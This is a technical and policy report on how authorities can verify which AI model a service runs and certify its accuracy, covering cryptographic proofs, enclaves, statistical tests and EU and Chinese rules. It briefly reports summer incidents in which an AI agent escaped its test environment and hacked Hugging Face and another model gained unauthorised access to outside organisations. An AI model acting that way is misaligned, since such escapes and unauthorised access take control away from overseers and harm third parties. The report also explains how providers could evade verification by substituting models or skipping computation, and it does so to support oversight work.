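An authority that has the weights could repeat a question and compare the answers, but the same weights can give different answers. One cause is the random choice of fragments, which stops being a problem if the firm records the random numbers or always takes the most probable fragment. Rounding is harder to control, because it makes a sum depend slightly on the order of its terms. That order depends on the chip type, the software version and how many other users' questions the chip is processing. When two fragments are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

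In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the same request 1,000 times to an open Qwen model with 235 billion weights, always taking the most probable next fragment of text. They got 80 different texts, which all began with the same 102 fragments. They then rewrote the calculations so that the results no longer depended on how many requests the model handled at once. All 1,000 texts came out the same, but the software ran more slowly.

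An authority can require such software on a particular type of chip, or it can accept small deviations. If it accepts deviations, a dishonest provider can skip some computation without being detected. In Song's tests with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a provider that knew exactly which minor parts of the attention step to leave out could have saved 12–15% of the computation on inputs of about 4,000 fragments, and 34–55% on inputs of 16,000 to 32,000. The outputs would have stayed within the range that rounding produces when a provider is honest, so users would probably not have noticed either.

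Repeating an answer also requires the weights, the full input, including any hidden instructions, and the random numbers. An outsider has none of these for a closed model.

### Zero-knowledge evaluation

Zero-knowledge proofs, which are still far too slow for the training of large models, can also show that a committed model produced a given answer. They rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose somebody claims that C is the product of two tables A and B, each with n rows and n columns. A checker picks a random column of numbers v and tests whether

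A(Bv) = Cv.

Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while testing a claimed product C takes 3n². For n = 5,000, the test reduces the count from 125 billion to 75 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in two billion for the primes in some recent systems. Proof systems extend this idea to a whole network and mask the numbers so that the checker learns nothing about the weights. The random numbers come from a hash of the prover's own commitments, so the prover cannot choose convenient ones.

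South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to test scores:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the weights and converts the network into a list of equations that link inputs, weights and outputs.
2. It runs the model on the test questions in the usual way and keeps the inputs and outputs.
3. For each output, it produces a proof that a model with the published hash turns this input into this output.
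4. It combines the proofs into a score. It can publish them all with the outputs, so that anyone can calculate the score, or produce one further proof that checks the others, compares the outputs with the answer key and reveals only the total.
5. Later, a user who doubts an answer can demand a proof for it. A provider that cannot produce one with the same hash fails the challenge.

Publishing the outputs lets outsiders calculate figures that the provider left out, such as the accuracy for one group of claimants. A proof that reveals only the overall score hides differences between groups.

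The last step checks that the model that was scored also produces the answers in daily use. The firm can supply each proof minutes or days after the answer, so the service does not slow down. If the firm secretly uses another model for 10% of its answers, an authority that challenges 30 answers at random would catch it about 96% of the time. If the firm does so for only 1% of answers, the authority would need about 300 challenges for a similar chance. The firm must not know in advance which answers the authority will pick.

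The method was far too slow for real chatbots in 2024. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 weights, and proving a single fragment took 46 minutes. A test of 500 multiple-choice questions, with one fragment per answer, would have taken 16 days.

### Proofs for larger models

Progress since then has been fast. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that uses one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, to prove answers from open models with about 30 billion weights. Anthropic and several universities released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that they tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each fragment.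 Maverick is probably the largest language model with detailed published proving times, although *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already described converting a DeepSeek model into a provable form.

The table also includes zkLLM, a 2024 system, with figures from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different chips, so the times are only roughly comparable.

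| System and model | Weights | One proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, nanoGPT | 250,000 | One fragment | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM, Llama 2 | 7 billion | One run of the model | 6.5 minutes | 0.2 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5 | 32.5 billion | 4,096 fragments of question and answer | 1.5 minutes | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
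| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | One fragment that follows a text of about 1,000 | 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17–21 seconds | Yes |

Most of these figures come from the systems' own developers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a repeat of one published measurement, for a model with 270 million weights. The repeat ran on a different computer and reached 89% of the published speed.

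At Solberg's rates, proving the answers to 300 test questions of up to 4,096 fragments each would take under eight hours and cost about $19 in computing time. The authority would need about an hour and a half to check the proofs, which would fill 42 GB. For a model of this size, it is therefore affordable to prove the answers in a test, but not every answer the chatbot gives, because a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the answer. Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead as about 72 times, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

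Systems differ in what their proofs cover. By default, FlashProve proves only which fragment the model ranks as most probable after a given text, which suits a multiple-choice test answered with one letter. According to Solberg, an optional setting checks every fragment of a stored reply, but it uses a looser rule and accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Someone could remove the three-week deadline from the end of a benefits answer without invalidating the proof. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. But it does not hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Solberg intends it for open models.

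Both systems also prove the calculations of a whole-number version of the model, because rounded arithmetic has no single correct result. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most probable fragment as the original at only 86% of the positions in a sample of Wikipedia text, but its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. If the firm proves its score with the whole-number version and serves customers with the original, the certificate again describes a model that customers don't use.

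Song's system avoids this problem by checking random parts of the ordinary calculation, testing whether each lies within the range that rounding error allows. The default settings guarantee only that less than half of the computation and less than half of the fragments are wrong, so a provider that replaced 49% of the fragments in every answer would pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073. Song's proof for a model with 600 million weights took 450 seconds, far slower for its size than Sable or FlashProve.

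*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs even less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, which takes about six milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, and then reveals only those along a random path through the network. A user can check the path in 12 milliseconds. One check is likely to catch a provider that ran a different model, but unlikely to catch one that falsified a few values.

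All these proofs depend on correct software. The FlashProve team used the proof checker Lean to prove that its protocol accepts only true statements. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise an exact match between the published paper, the Lean version and the running code. An authority should examine the checking program first, because a sound checker would reject false claims even if the program that produces the proofs had a fault. Such a fault may still stop an honest firm from proving its score, or leak the firm's weights.

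### Attestable Audits

Another method uses special hardware and takes less computation. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor with encrypted memory, which even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. It can issue an attestation, which is a signed statement of which program it has loaded. The manufacturer controls the secret key used to sign it.

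Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to solve a common dispute. A developer won't hand over its weights, and an auditor won't hand over secret test questions. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and the marking program.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. Its attestation confirms which image is running and that the key belongs to it.
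3. The auditor and the provider each check the attestation. The auditor then encrypts the questions and the marking program for the enclave, and the provider encrypts the weights. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The enclave hashes the files, runs the test and releases a single total score. It signs a statement that links the hashes to the score and publishes it in a public log.
5. For everyday use, an enclave loads the model again. It compares the hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ.
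6. A user sends an encrypted question. The answer comes back with a signed statement that ties together the model, the question, the answer and the test score.

If the benefits chatbot ran this way, a claimant appealing a decision could show which model gave the advice and how that model had scored.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues rounded each weight to 4 bits to save memory. The model scored 51.4% on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A version with 16-bit weights on an ordinary GPU scored 58.9%. The 4-bit model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on two ordinary servers without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues attribute these smaller differences to the random choice of fragments, so an attested score still needs a confidence interval.

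The paper puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but its price table suggests that this figure is for an ordinary server without an enclave, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 fragments against $0.12 for the GPU. The enclave cost $5.80, or about 48 times as much as the GPU. Even so, a test of 300 questions with answers of 400 fragments would cost only about $7 in the enclave and finish in 18 hours. Everyday use is the bigger problem, because at 1.84 fragments per second a case handler would wait more than three and a half minutes for each answer.

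The procedure also has an optional first step that weakens the link between test and use. An enclave makes a compressed copy of the model and signs a statement that the copy came from the original. The provider can then have the copy audited but deploy the original. The signature does not prove that the two behave alike, and the prototype's scores of 51.4% and 58.9% suggest that they may not. An authority that wants a certificate for the deployed chatbot should insist on testing the version that the agency will use.

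### GPU enclaves and broken protections

Nvidia's H100 and later chips can run enclaves on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected this to reduce the overhead to as little as five times ordinary inference, but noted in 2025 that such an enclave could not yet span several GPUs, which large models need. *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey by dcolley (2026), calls GPU enclaves the practical way to deploy attestation and mentions a Tinfoil product whose attestation includes a commitment to the weights. The commitment matters because a basic attestation covers only the software that the enclave started with. The enclave usually loads the weights later, so unless that software hashes them, the signature would be just as valid for a different model.

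Researchers have repeatedly broken hardware protections of this kind. Some attackers deduce secrets from side effects such as timing, others interfere with the processor while it runs, and others give it false information about where its data are in memory. Manufacturers fix many of these flaws with updates, and an attestation includes the software version, so an authority can refuse outdated versions. But anyone who extracts a signing key can sign false statements about any model until the manufacturer revokes the key.

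Nvidia's documentation excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's protections, according to noze. This complicates certification because the firm being examined, or a cloud company it pays, has physical access to the machine. Song adds that attestation shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer and does not cover Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that an attacker would have to break all of them to produce a false score. But breaking any one of them would be enough to leak the weights and the secret questions. An authority should therefore use several enclaves if it mainly fears a false score, though a developer more worried about theft will prefer one.

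### Testing a service from outside

If the firm offers neither proofs nor attestations, the authority can still look for signs that the model has changed. Asking the chatbot which model it is doesn't help, because the standing instructions can dictate the reply. A statistical comparison is more reliable. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared sets of answers from a reference copy of a model with answers from a commercial service. Let k(x, y) be a measure of how similar two texts are, such as the share of positions with the same character. With x and x′ from the reference copy, and y and y′ from the service, they estimated

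average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The result is close to zero if the two sources behave alike. To decide whether it is surprisingly large, a computer shuffles the answers into two new groups many times and recalculates the result each time. If the original result exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the sources probably differ.

"Model Equality Testing" (Gao et al., 2024) presents a statistical test of whether a service's answers match those of a reference model. With about ten answers per question, the test typically detected altered models 77% of the time. Of 31 tested services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, since a service may have compressed the weights openly or made a mistake in its settings.

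The test costs little because no lawyer has to mark the answers. For a closed model, the authority has no reference copy, but it can record answers on the day of the accuracy test and compare later answers with them. This shows whether the chatbot has changed since that day, but not which model it was running then. If the authority detects a change, it has reason to repeat the accuracy test, because the new version may be better or worse.

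Occasional substitution is much harder to detect than full replacement. If the advertised model begins its answer to a question with "Yes" 60% of the time and a cheaper model does so 50% of the time, the authority needs about 390 answers from each of the advertised and deployed models to detect a full replacement four times out of five. If the firm uses the cheaper model for only a tenth of requests, the difference shrinks to one percentage point, and the authority needs about 38,000 answers from each. Comparing whole texts helps, but the number of answers needed still grows with the inverse square of the share of requests substituted.

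A firm could also recognise the authority's account and always give it the better model. The authority should therefore send its questions through the agency's own account, mixed with the case handlers' queries. Challenges that demand a proof for a past answer avoid this weakness, because the firm gave the answer before the challenge arrived.

### What a valid proof leaves open

South and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An enclave would have signed the perfect robustness score on the French bank's dashboard, although the score came from a substitute test that every model passed. The signature would have correctly confirmed that the program ran on that model and produced 1.000.

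A firm can also prove the scores from ten evaluations and show the authority only the best. An enclave that automatically publishes every result in a public log prevents this if the firm cannot stop a run when the score looks poor. The authority can also require the firm to register each run before it starts, and count missing results as failures.

Proofs work best when a program can do the marking. In a multiple-choice test, the program compares two letters, and the proof can include that comparison. The benefits chatbot writes explanations, which lawyers have to mark. A proof can establish which 300 answers the committed model gave, and the lawyers can sign their marks, but the authority has to trust the lawyers. If another language model does the marking, the firm can commit to that model and prove its verdicts too. That proof would show only that the second model accepted an answer, which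 could still be wrong.

The weights are also only part of the chatbot. The firm could keep them unchanged and add a standing instruction to keep answers short, which might make the chatbot leave out deadlines. A Sable proof would reveal the change, because the checker sees the entire input, including the instructions. A firm that wants to keep its instructions secret needs a system like Song's, in which the provider commits to them along with the weights. With either system, the search program that selects legal texts for each question runs outside the language model. A proof about the model can show that the model received an outdated paragraph on self-employment and answered accordingly, but not why the search program chose that paragraph.

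## How an authority would carry out the check

An authority can use random samples, proofs and attested tests only if it has the right to demand them and staff who can judge them. In the EU, different bodies have that right for the benefits chatbot, which is a high-risk system, and for the general-purpose model inside it.

### Who examines a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. In most Annex III areas, including public benefits, the provider does this alone, so no outsider has to test the chatbot before case handlers start using it. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical file, and confirms that its design process matches the file. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. Levy and Perl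 report that legal scholars see this self-certification as the central weakness in the Act's enforcement.

Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, mainly check biometric systems and regulated products such as medical devices. They get full access to the training, validation and test data, and they must run their own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy them. As a last resort, they can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. Their certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products.

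However, an outside assessor does not necessarily test the product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the implants, although it had to act on evidence of a fault. The EU has since tightened the rules for medical devices. A body that certified a chatbot by only reading the provider's file could miss a defect in the same way.

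The national market surveillance authority is likely to be the first outsider to examine the benefits chatbot, and only after the chatbot is in use. It can demand the technical file and the data sets. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Many countries were slow to prepare for this work. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single contact point, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

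### The missing standard for accuracy and robustness

Neither the provider nor the authority has an official method for deciding whether accuracy is "appropriate", though European standards are supposed to supply one. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness as separate areas for them to cover. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

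Until early 2026, a single draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both accuracy and robustness. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the working group had revised it by February and was about to send it to the Commission. The standards bodies then divided the material differently. In Portail Qualité's July list, Part 2 covers transparency, and no part covers accuracy or robustness. Accuracy has since become Part 4 and robustness Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page for Part 4 gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the German project, the same date DIN gives for Part 5.

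DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with an abstract about transparency and a draft dated January 2027. Anyone who orders the accuracy standard by its old number may therefore receive a document about transparency.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the drafts on accuracy and robustness set numerical thresholds, because the standards bodies keep unfinished drafts confidential. The published descriptions suggest they do not. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes Part 4 as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" that are not specific to any sector. The Serbian standards institute's page for the earlier draft (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*) mentions "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular applications. A single minimum accuracy would make little sense for both a benefits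 chatbot and a program that reads X-rays. The standard will more likely set out how providers should choose, justify and test a metric, and let them decide the minimum score.

The AI Act standards are also behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of finishing them by the end of 2026. To speed up the work, the two bodies asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry went well. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page shows that Part 1, on logging, entered its public enquiry on 28 May 2026. With national projects for accuracy and robustness starting only in August, those two parts will probably miss the target.

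One standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, has been approved. It first failed to win enough votes and drew 1,288 comments, but by July Portail Qualité listed it as published. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, CEN-CENELEC expected the Official Journal to cite it later in 2026. The standard governs how a provider organises its work, so a firm could follow it carefully and still sell a chatbot that is wrong about self-employment in three cases out of ten, as long as the firm had documented and accepted that risk.

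Two international projects may be more useful to a tester. ISO/IEC 23282 covers how to select, apply and interpret evaluation methods for language systems, and ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. ETUC reported in February that members had approved the first with comments and were voting on the second. A national authority could borrow methods from both without waiting for Parts 4 and 5, but a provider that followed them would not gain the presumption of compliance.

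### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Office, not the national authorities, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The information it can expect to receive about the largest models mostly follows the voluntary Code of Practice. Under Measure 10.1 of the Code's safety and security chapter, developers keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into other systems, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures, and give them to the AI Office on request.

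An appendix to the chapter sets rules for the quality of evaluations. An evaluation needs internal validity, meaning that its result is correct for the test conditions and not caused by a flaw in the method. It also needs external validity, meaning that the result is evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. Other people should be able to reproduce it. The Code mentions adequate sample sizes and statistical significance as aspects of internal validity, but it sets no minimum sample size and no permitted failure rate. A developer could therefore satisfy it with 50 conversations or 5,000, depending on how it justified the number.

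The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer does not need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. The second exception could matter because few organisations can test whether a model could help someone with biological weapons.

The chapter's main limitation for the benefits agency is that it covers systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control over a model. A developer can follow every measure without asking the model a question about sickness benefit.

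### What the AI Office can demand, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to take three steps in turn. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to judge compliance when the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. For this evaluation, it can require access through the developer interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to correct a fault and, in serious cases, to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

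The AI Office used the first power quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their additional duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had not published a summary of their training content.

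The best-known requests followed two incidents in the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the first test of the new powers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all.

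If the formal answers also fall short, the AI Office will have a legal ground for testing the models itself. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, September 2026) reported one instance of access, but a company can also grant access voluntarily, so this may not have been an evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office still seems to be working out how to run such tests, since the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

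The evaluation unit's small staff limits what it can do. Just before enforcement began it had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a request. The unit also has more urgent priorities than the accuracy of legal advice. When the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum in November, its review of the technology covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

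An authority with more access would still need a standard for what counts as a pass. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would reveal them without prescribing any. This would make developers' reports easier to compare, but it would not give the AI Office a reason to reject one, because a developer could still choose a low standard and disclose it.

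### A certifier at work

Private certifiers have started work before the standards are ready. TÜV Austria, an inspection company separate from TÜV Rheinland, has been developing an audit catalogue for machine-learning systems with the Johannes Kepler University in Linz since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue, which covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. Auditors have already used it on several systems in production.

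The functional part rests on three steps:

1. Define the application domain in statistical terms, so that it is clear which inputs belong to it and how often each kind occurs.
2. Set minimum performance requirements according to the risk.
3. Test whether the system meets them on independent samples from the domain.

For the benefits chatbot, the domain might be all questions about sickness benefit that case handlers type in German, in the proportions found in the agency's log. The requirements could be that no more than 5% of answers omit a condition, and no more than 0.5% wrongly tell an eligible claimant that they do not qualify. To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot meets the second requirement, the auditors would need 598 answers with no such error. They would draw the questions themselves, or at least make sure the firm had not used them during development.

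These steps supply most of a certificate, with the first two as the specification and the third as the evidence. Drawing the sample from the domain also supports validity in use. Such a certificate can go wrong through faults that Schweighofer and colleagues say they encountered in practice: data leakage, inadequate definitions of the domain, neglected biases and a lack of controls for drift.

Leakage can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the firm collects 3,000 questions from 300 claimants' letters, ten from each, and randomly sets aside 10% of the questions for testing. Nearly every letter with a question in the test set will also have questions in the training set. The chatbot may answer well because it has learned the facts of those letters, and do worse on a new one. The firm should set aside whole letters instead. A poor domain definition is just as easy to overlook. If the firm defines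 the domain as "questions about sickness benefit" without saying whether it includes self-employed claimants, an auditor can only test whatever mix happens to be in the sample. Without a control for drift, nobody would notice in January that parliament had changed the rules.

The method suits a program that sorts X-rays better than it suits one that writes text. Schweighofer and colleagues explain supervised learning as training in which each input has a target answer, so a tester can measure how far the output is from the target. An explanation of benefit law can be worded in many acceptable ways, so the auditors would also need a marking guide and lawyers to apply it.

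The domain is the more fundamental problem. A general-purpose model has no single application domain to sample from, since people use it for poems, contracts and computer code. The catalogue could therefore support a certificate for the benefits chatbot but not for the model inside it, and a firm that used the same model for housing benefit would need a second certificate. Users may also make requests outside the certified domain. For example, case handlers might start asking the chatbot to draft letters, which the certificate would not cover, and they would see no warning on the screen. The firm could make the chatbot refuse such requests, but the auditors would then have to test the refusals too.

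### Fixing the failure rate in advance

TÜV Austria can set a minimum performance for each client, but a private company has no authority to decide what risk the public should accept. In a proposal published in April 2026, Levy and Perl give this decision to the state. An authority first publicly fixes the permitted failure rate δ and the range of inputs ε, and the statistical test follows. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which also reflects a number of accidents that society tolerates in exchange for mobility.

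The separation prevents the developer from choosing its own pass mark after seeing the results. It also lets people who might suffer from the errors object to the pass mark before anyone uses the system, whereas today a firm may make the same value judgement without telling anybody.

The first objection is that nobody has agreed on a maximum error rate. Levy and Perl leave the method of choosing it to politics, and they note that aviation took decades to reach its limit. For benefits, an authority could start by measuring how often case handlers make mistakes without the chatbot. If they misjudge 6% of questions, the authority could set the limit at 6%. A chatbot that met this limit could still do more concentrated harm, because 50 case handlers make different mistakes, while one chatbot may make the same mistake for every self-employed claimant in the country.

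Levy and Perl do address uneven risks with what they call a risk budget. The authority divides the inputs into types, estimates the share ω_i of each type in use, and gives each its own limit δ_i, such that

ω₁δ₁ + ω₂δ₂ + … ≤ δ.

Suppose the overall limit is 1%, and 90% of questions are simple and 10% are about self-employment. Limits of 0.5% for the simple questions and 5.5% for the others would meet the overall limit exactly, since 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, but self-employed claimants would face eleven times the risk of a wrong answer. If an authority fixed only the overall δ, the developer could choose these limits.

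The second stage also has a loophole. If the scores do not follow the bell curve that RoMA requires, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε to a range in which they do and marking the rest as uncertified. But the authority was supposed to set ε according to how people use the system. If a developer can drop typing errors from the range because their scores don't fit the curve, what the certificate covers depends on the tool's mathematics instead of on how people use the system.

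Their braking example includes no measurements, so it can't confirm the method's statistical properties under realistic industrial conditions, although they write that it does. They acknowledge elsewhere that industry has not adopted the tools and that a full validation, with a real deployed system and repeated certification after updates, is still to come.

None of these problems affects the two-stage structure. An authority could fix δ and the domain, as proposed, and replace RoMA with a binomial test on real questions.

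### China's pass marks

China has published numerical limits for generative AI. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, developed from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The minimum samples and pass marks below come from the 2024 document. The binding details are in the newer standard and may differ.

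| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark in the 2024 document |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Generated answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
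| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

People check the training data by acceptance sampling, with a limit of 160 unacceptable items in the sample. A corpus with 3% unacceptable items would almost always pass, one with 4% would pass about half the time, and one with 5% would almost never pass. The limit is generous, since a corpus of 100 million documents could pass with four million unacceptable ones.

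The limits for answers apply to the measured score rather than to the true rate. A service that gets exactly 900 of 1,000 questions right passes, although the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 88% to 92%. A service with a true rate of 89% would pass about one time in six.

The last two tests in the table are meant to be used together. A model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second, so a provider can't pass both by making its model safe but useless. European rules do not include an equivalent pair of tests.

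The standard for acceptable content is very different from accuracy in the European sense. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. Inaccurate content appears near the end, as a risk for services with high safety needs such as medical information. Levy and Perl observe that Chinese rules classify risk mainly by how much a system can shape political discourse. A chatbot could therefore pass with 96% and 90% and still give wrong advice about benefits.

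The provider also builds the question bank, so it could train the model on those questions, and it can run the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. Officials provide a partial check, because providers of services to the public must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were putting their own questions to companies' models. The Chinese rules show that a state can set numerical limits for language models and apply them to many products, but they provide little evidence that those limits are the right ones.

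### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone who works inside a firm might be able to find out how many earlier tests it ran and which weights it deployed, which an outsider who only sends questions cannot do. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

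OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives an idea of how useful such access is. METR used internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and separately concluded that the company's own risk report had understated the acceleration. Evidently, an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can still contradict it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central point, and a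 certificate should make that trust unnecessary.

The comparison with banks is also imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can fine or close the bank, and the bank cannot send the examiner away, while METR can only publish its findings. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. This would be much closer to the banking model, because the teams could report what they found to an office with the power to demand corrections.

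Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies choose the auditors.

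These arrangements all concern safety at the developer, not the accuracy of products that other firms build. They could still help certify the benefits chatbot. An embedded evaluator could confirm that the weights behind the developer interface in June were the ones tested in March, which would otherwise require a cryptographic proof or an enclave.

### Testing again after an update

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. For the benefits chatbot, the firm would assess itself again. For the most capable models, the Code of Practice calls for an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Levy and Perl would require recertification after every material update. They consider this easy because a tester only has to sample the new version and check it against the same δ and ε.

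They add that a new test either confirms or defeats the original certificate, but a test of ordinary size can easily do neither. On a test of 300 questions, seven or fewer wrong answers support a claim of 95% accuracy, 24 or more refute it, and anything from eight to 23 is inconclusive. A chatbot that is right 97.5% of the time gets seven or fewer wrong only about half the time, so it could easily pass in March and fail to pass in June without having changed. The authority should decide beforehand what to do after an inconclusive result, for instance test a second sample of a fixed size.

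Frequent tests are expensive because lawyers have to mark the answers, but comparing the old and new versions can save much of their time. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 recent questions, and a program picks out the 80 pairs of answers with different conclusions. The lawyers mark only those pairs. They find that 45 answers changed from right to wrong, 25 from wrong to right, and ten from one wrong answer to another. If the update had not changed accuracy, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 25 would occur by chance only about one time in 40. The new version is about two percentage points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.6.

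Random variation in the chatbot's answers adds changes in both directions, so it does not favour either version. However, the method works only if the program reliably recognises a changed conclusion and the old version is still running. If the developer switches off the old version on the day of the update, the firm has nothing to compare with, so their agreement on technical access should include a period in which both versions are available.

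### Keeping the questions secret

Testing a system through a normal connection reveals the questions to the firm and, if its chatbot is built on someone else's model, to that model's developer. Either company could store the questions and train on them, perhaps unintentionally. An authority can ask for a contract that forbids this, use an enclave, or run the system on its own computers.

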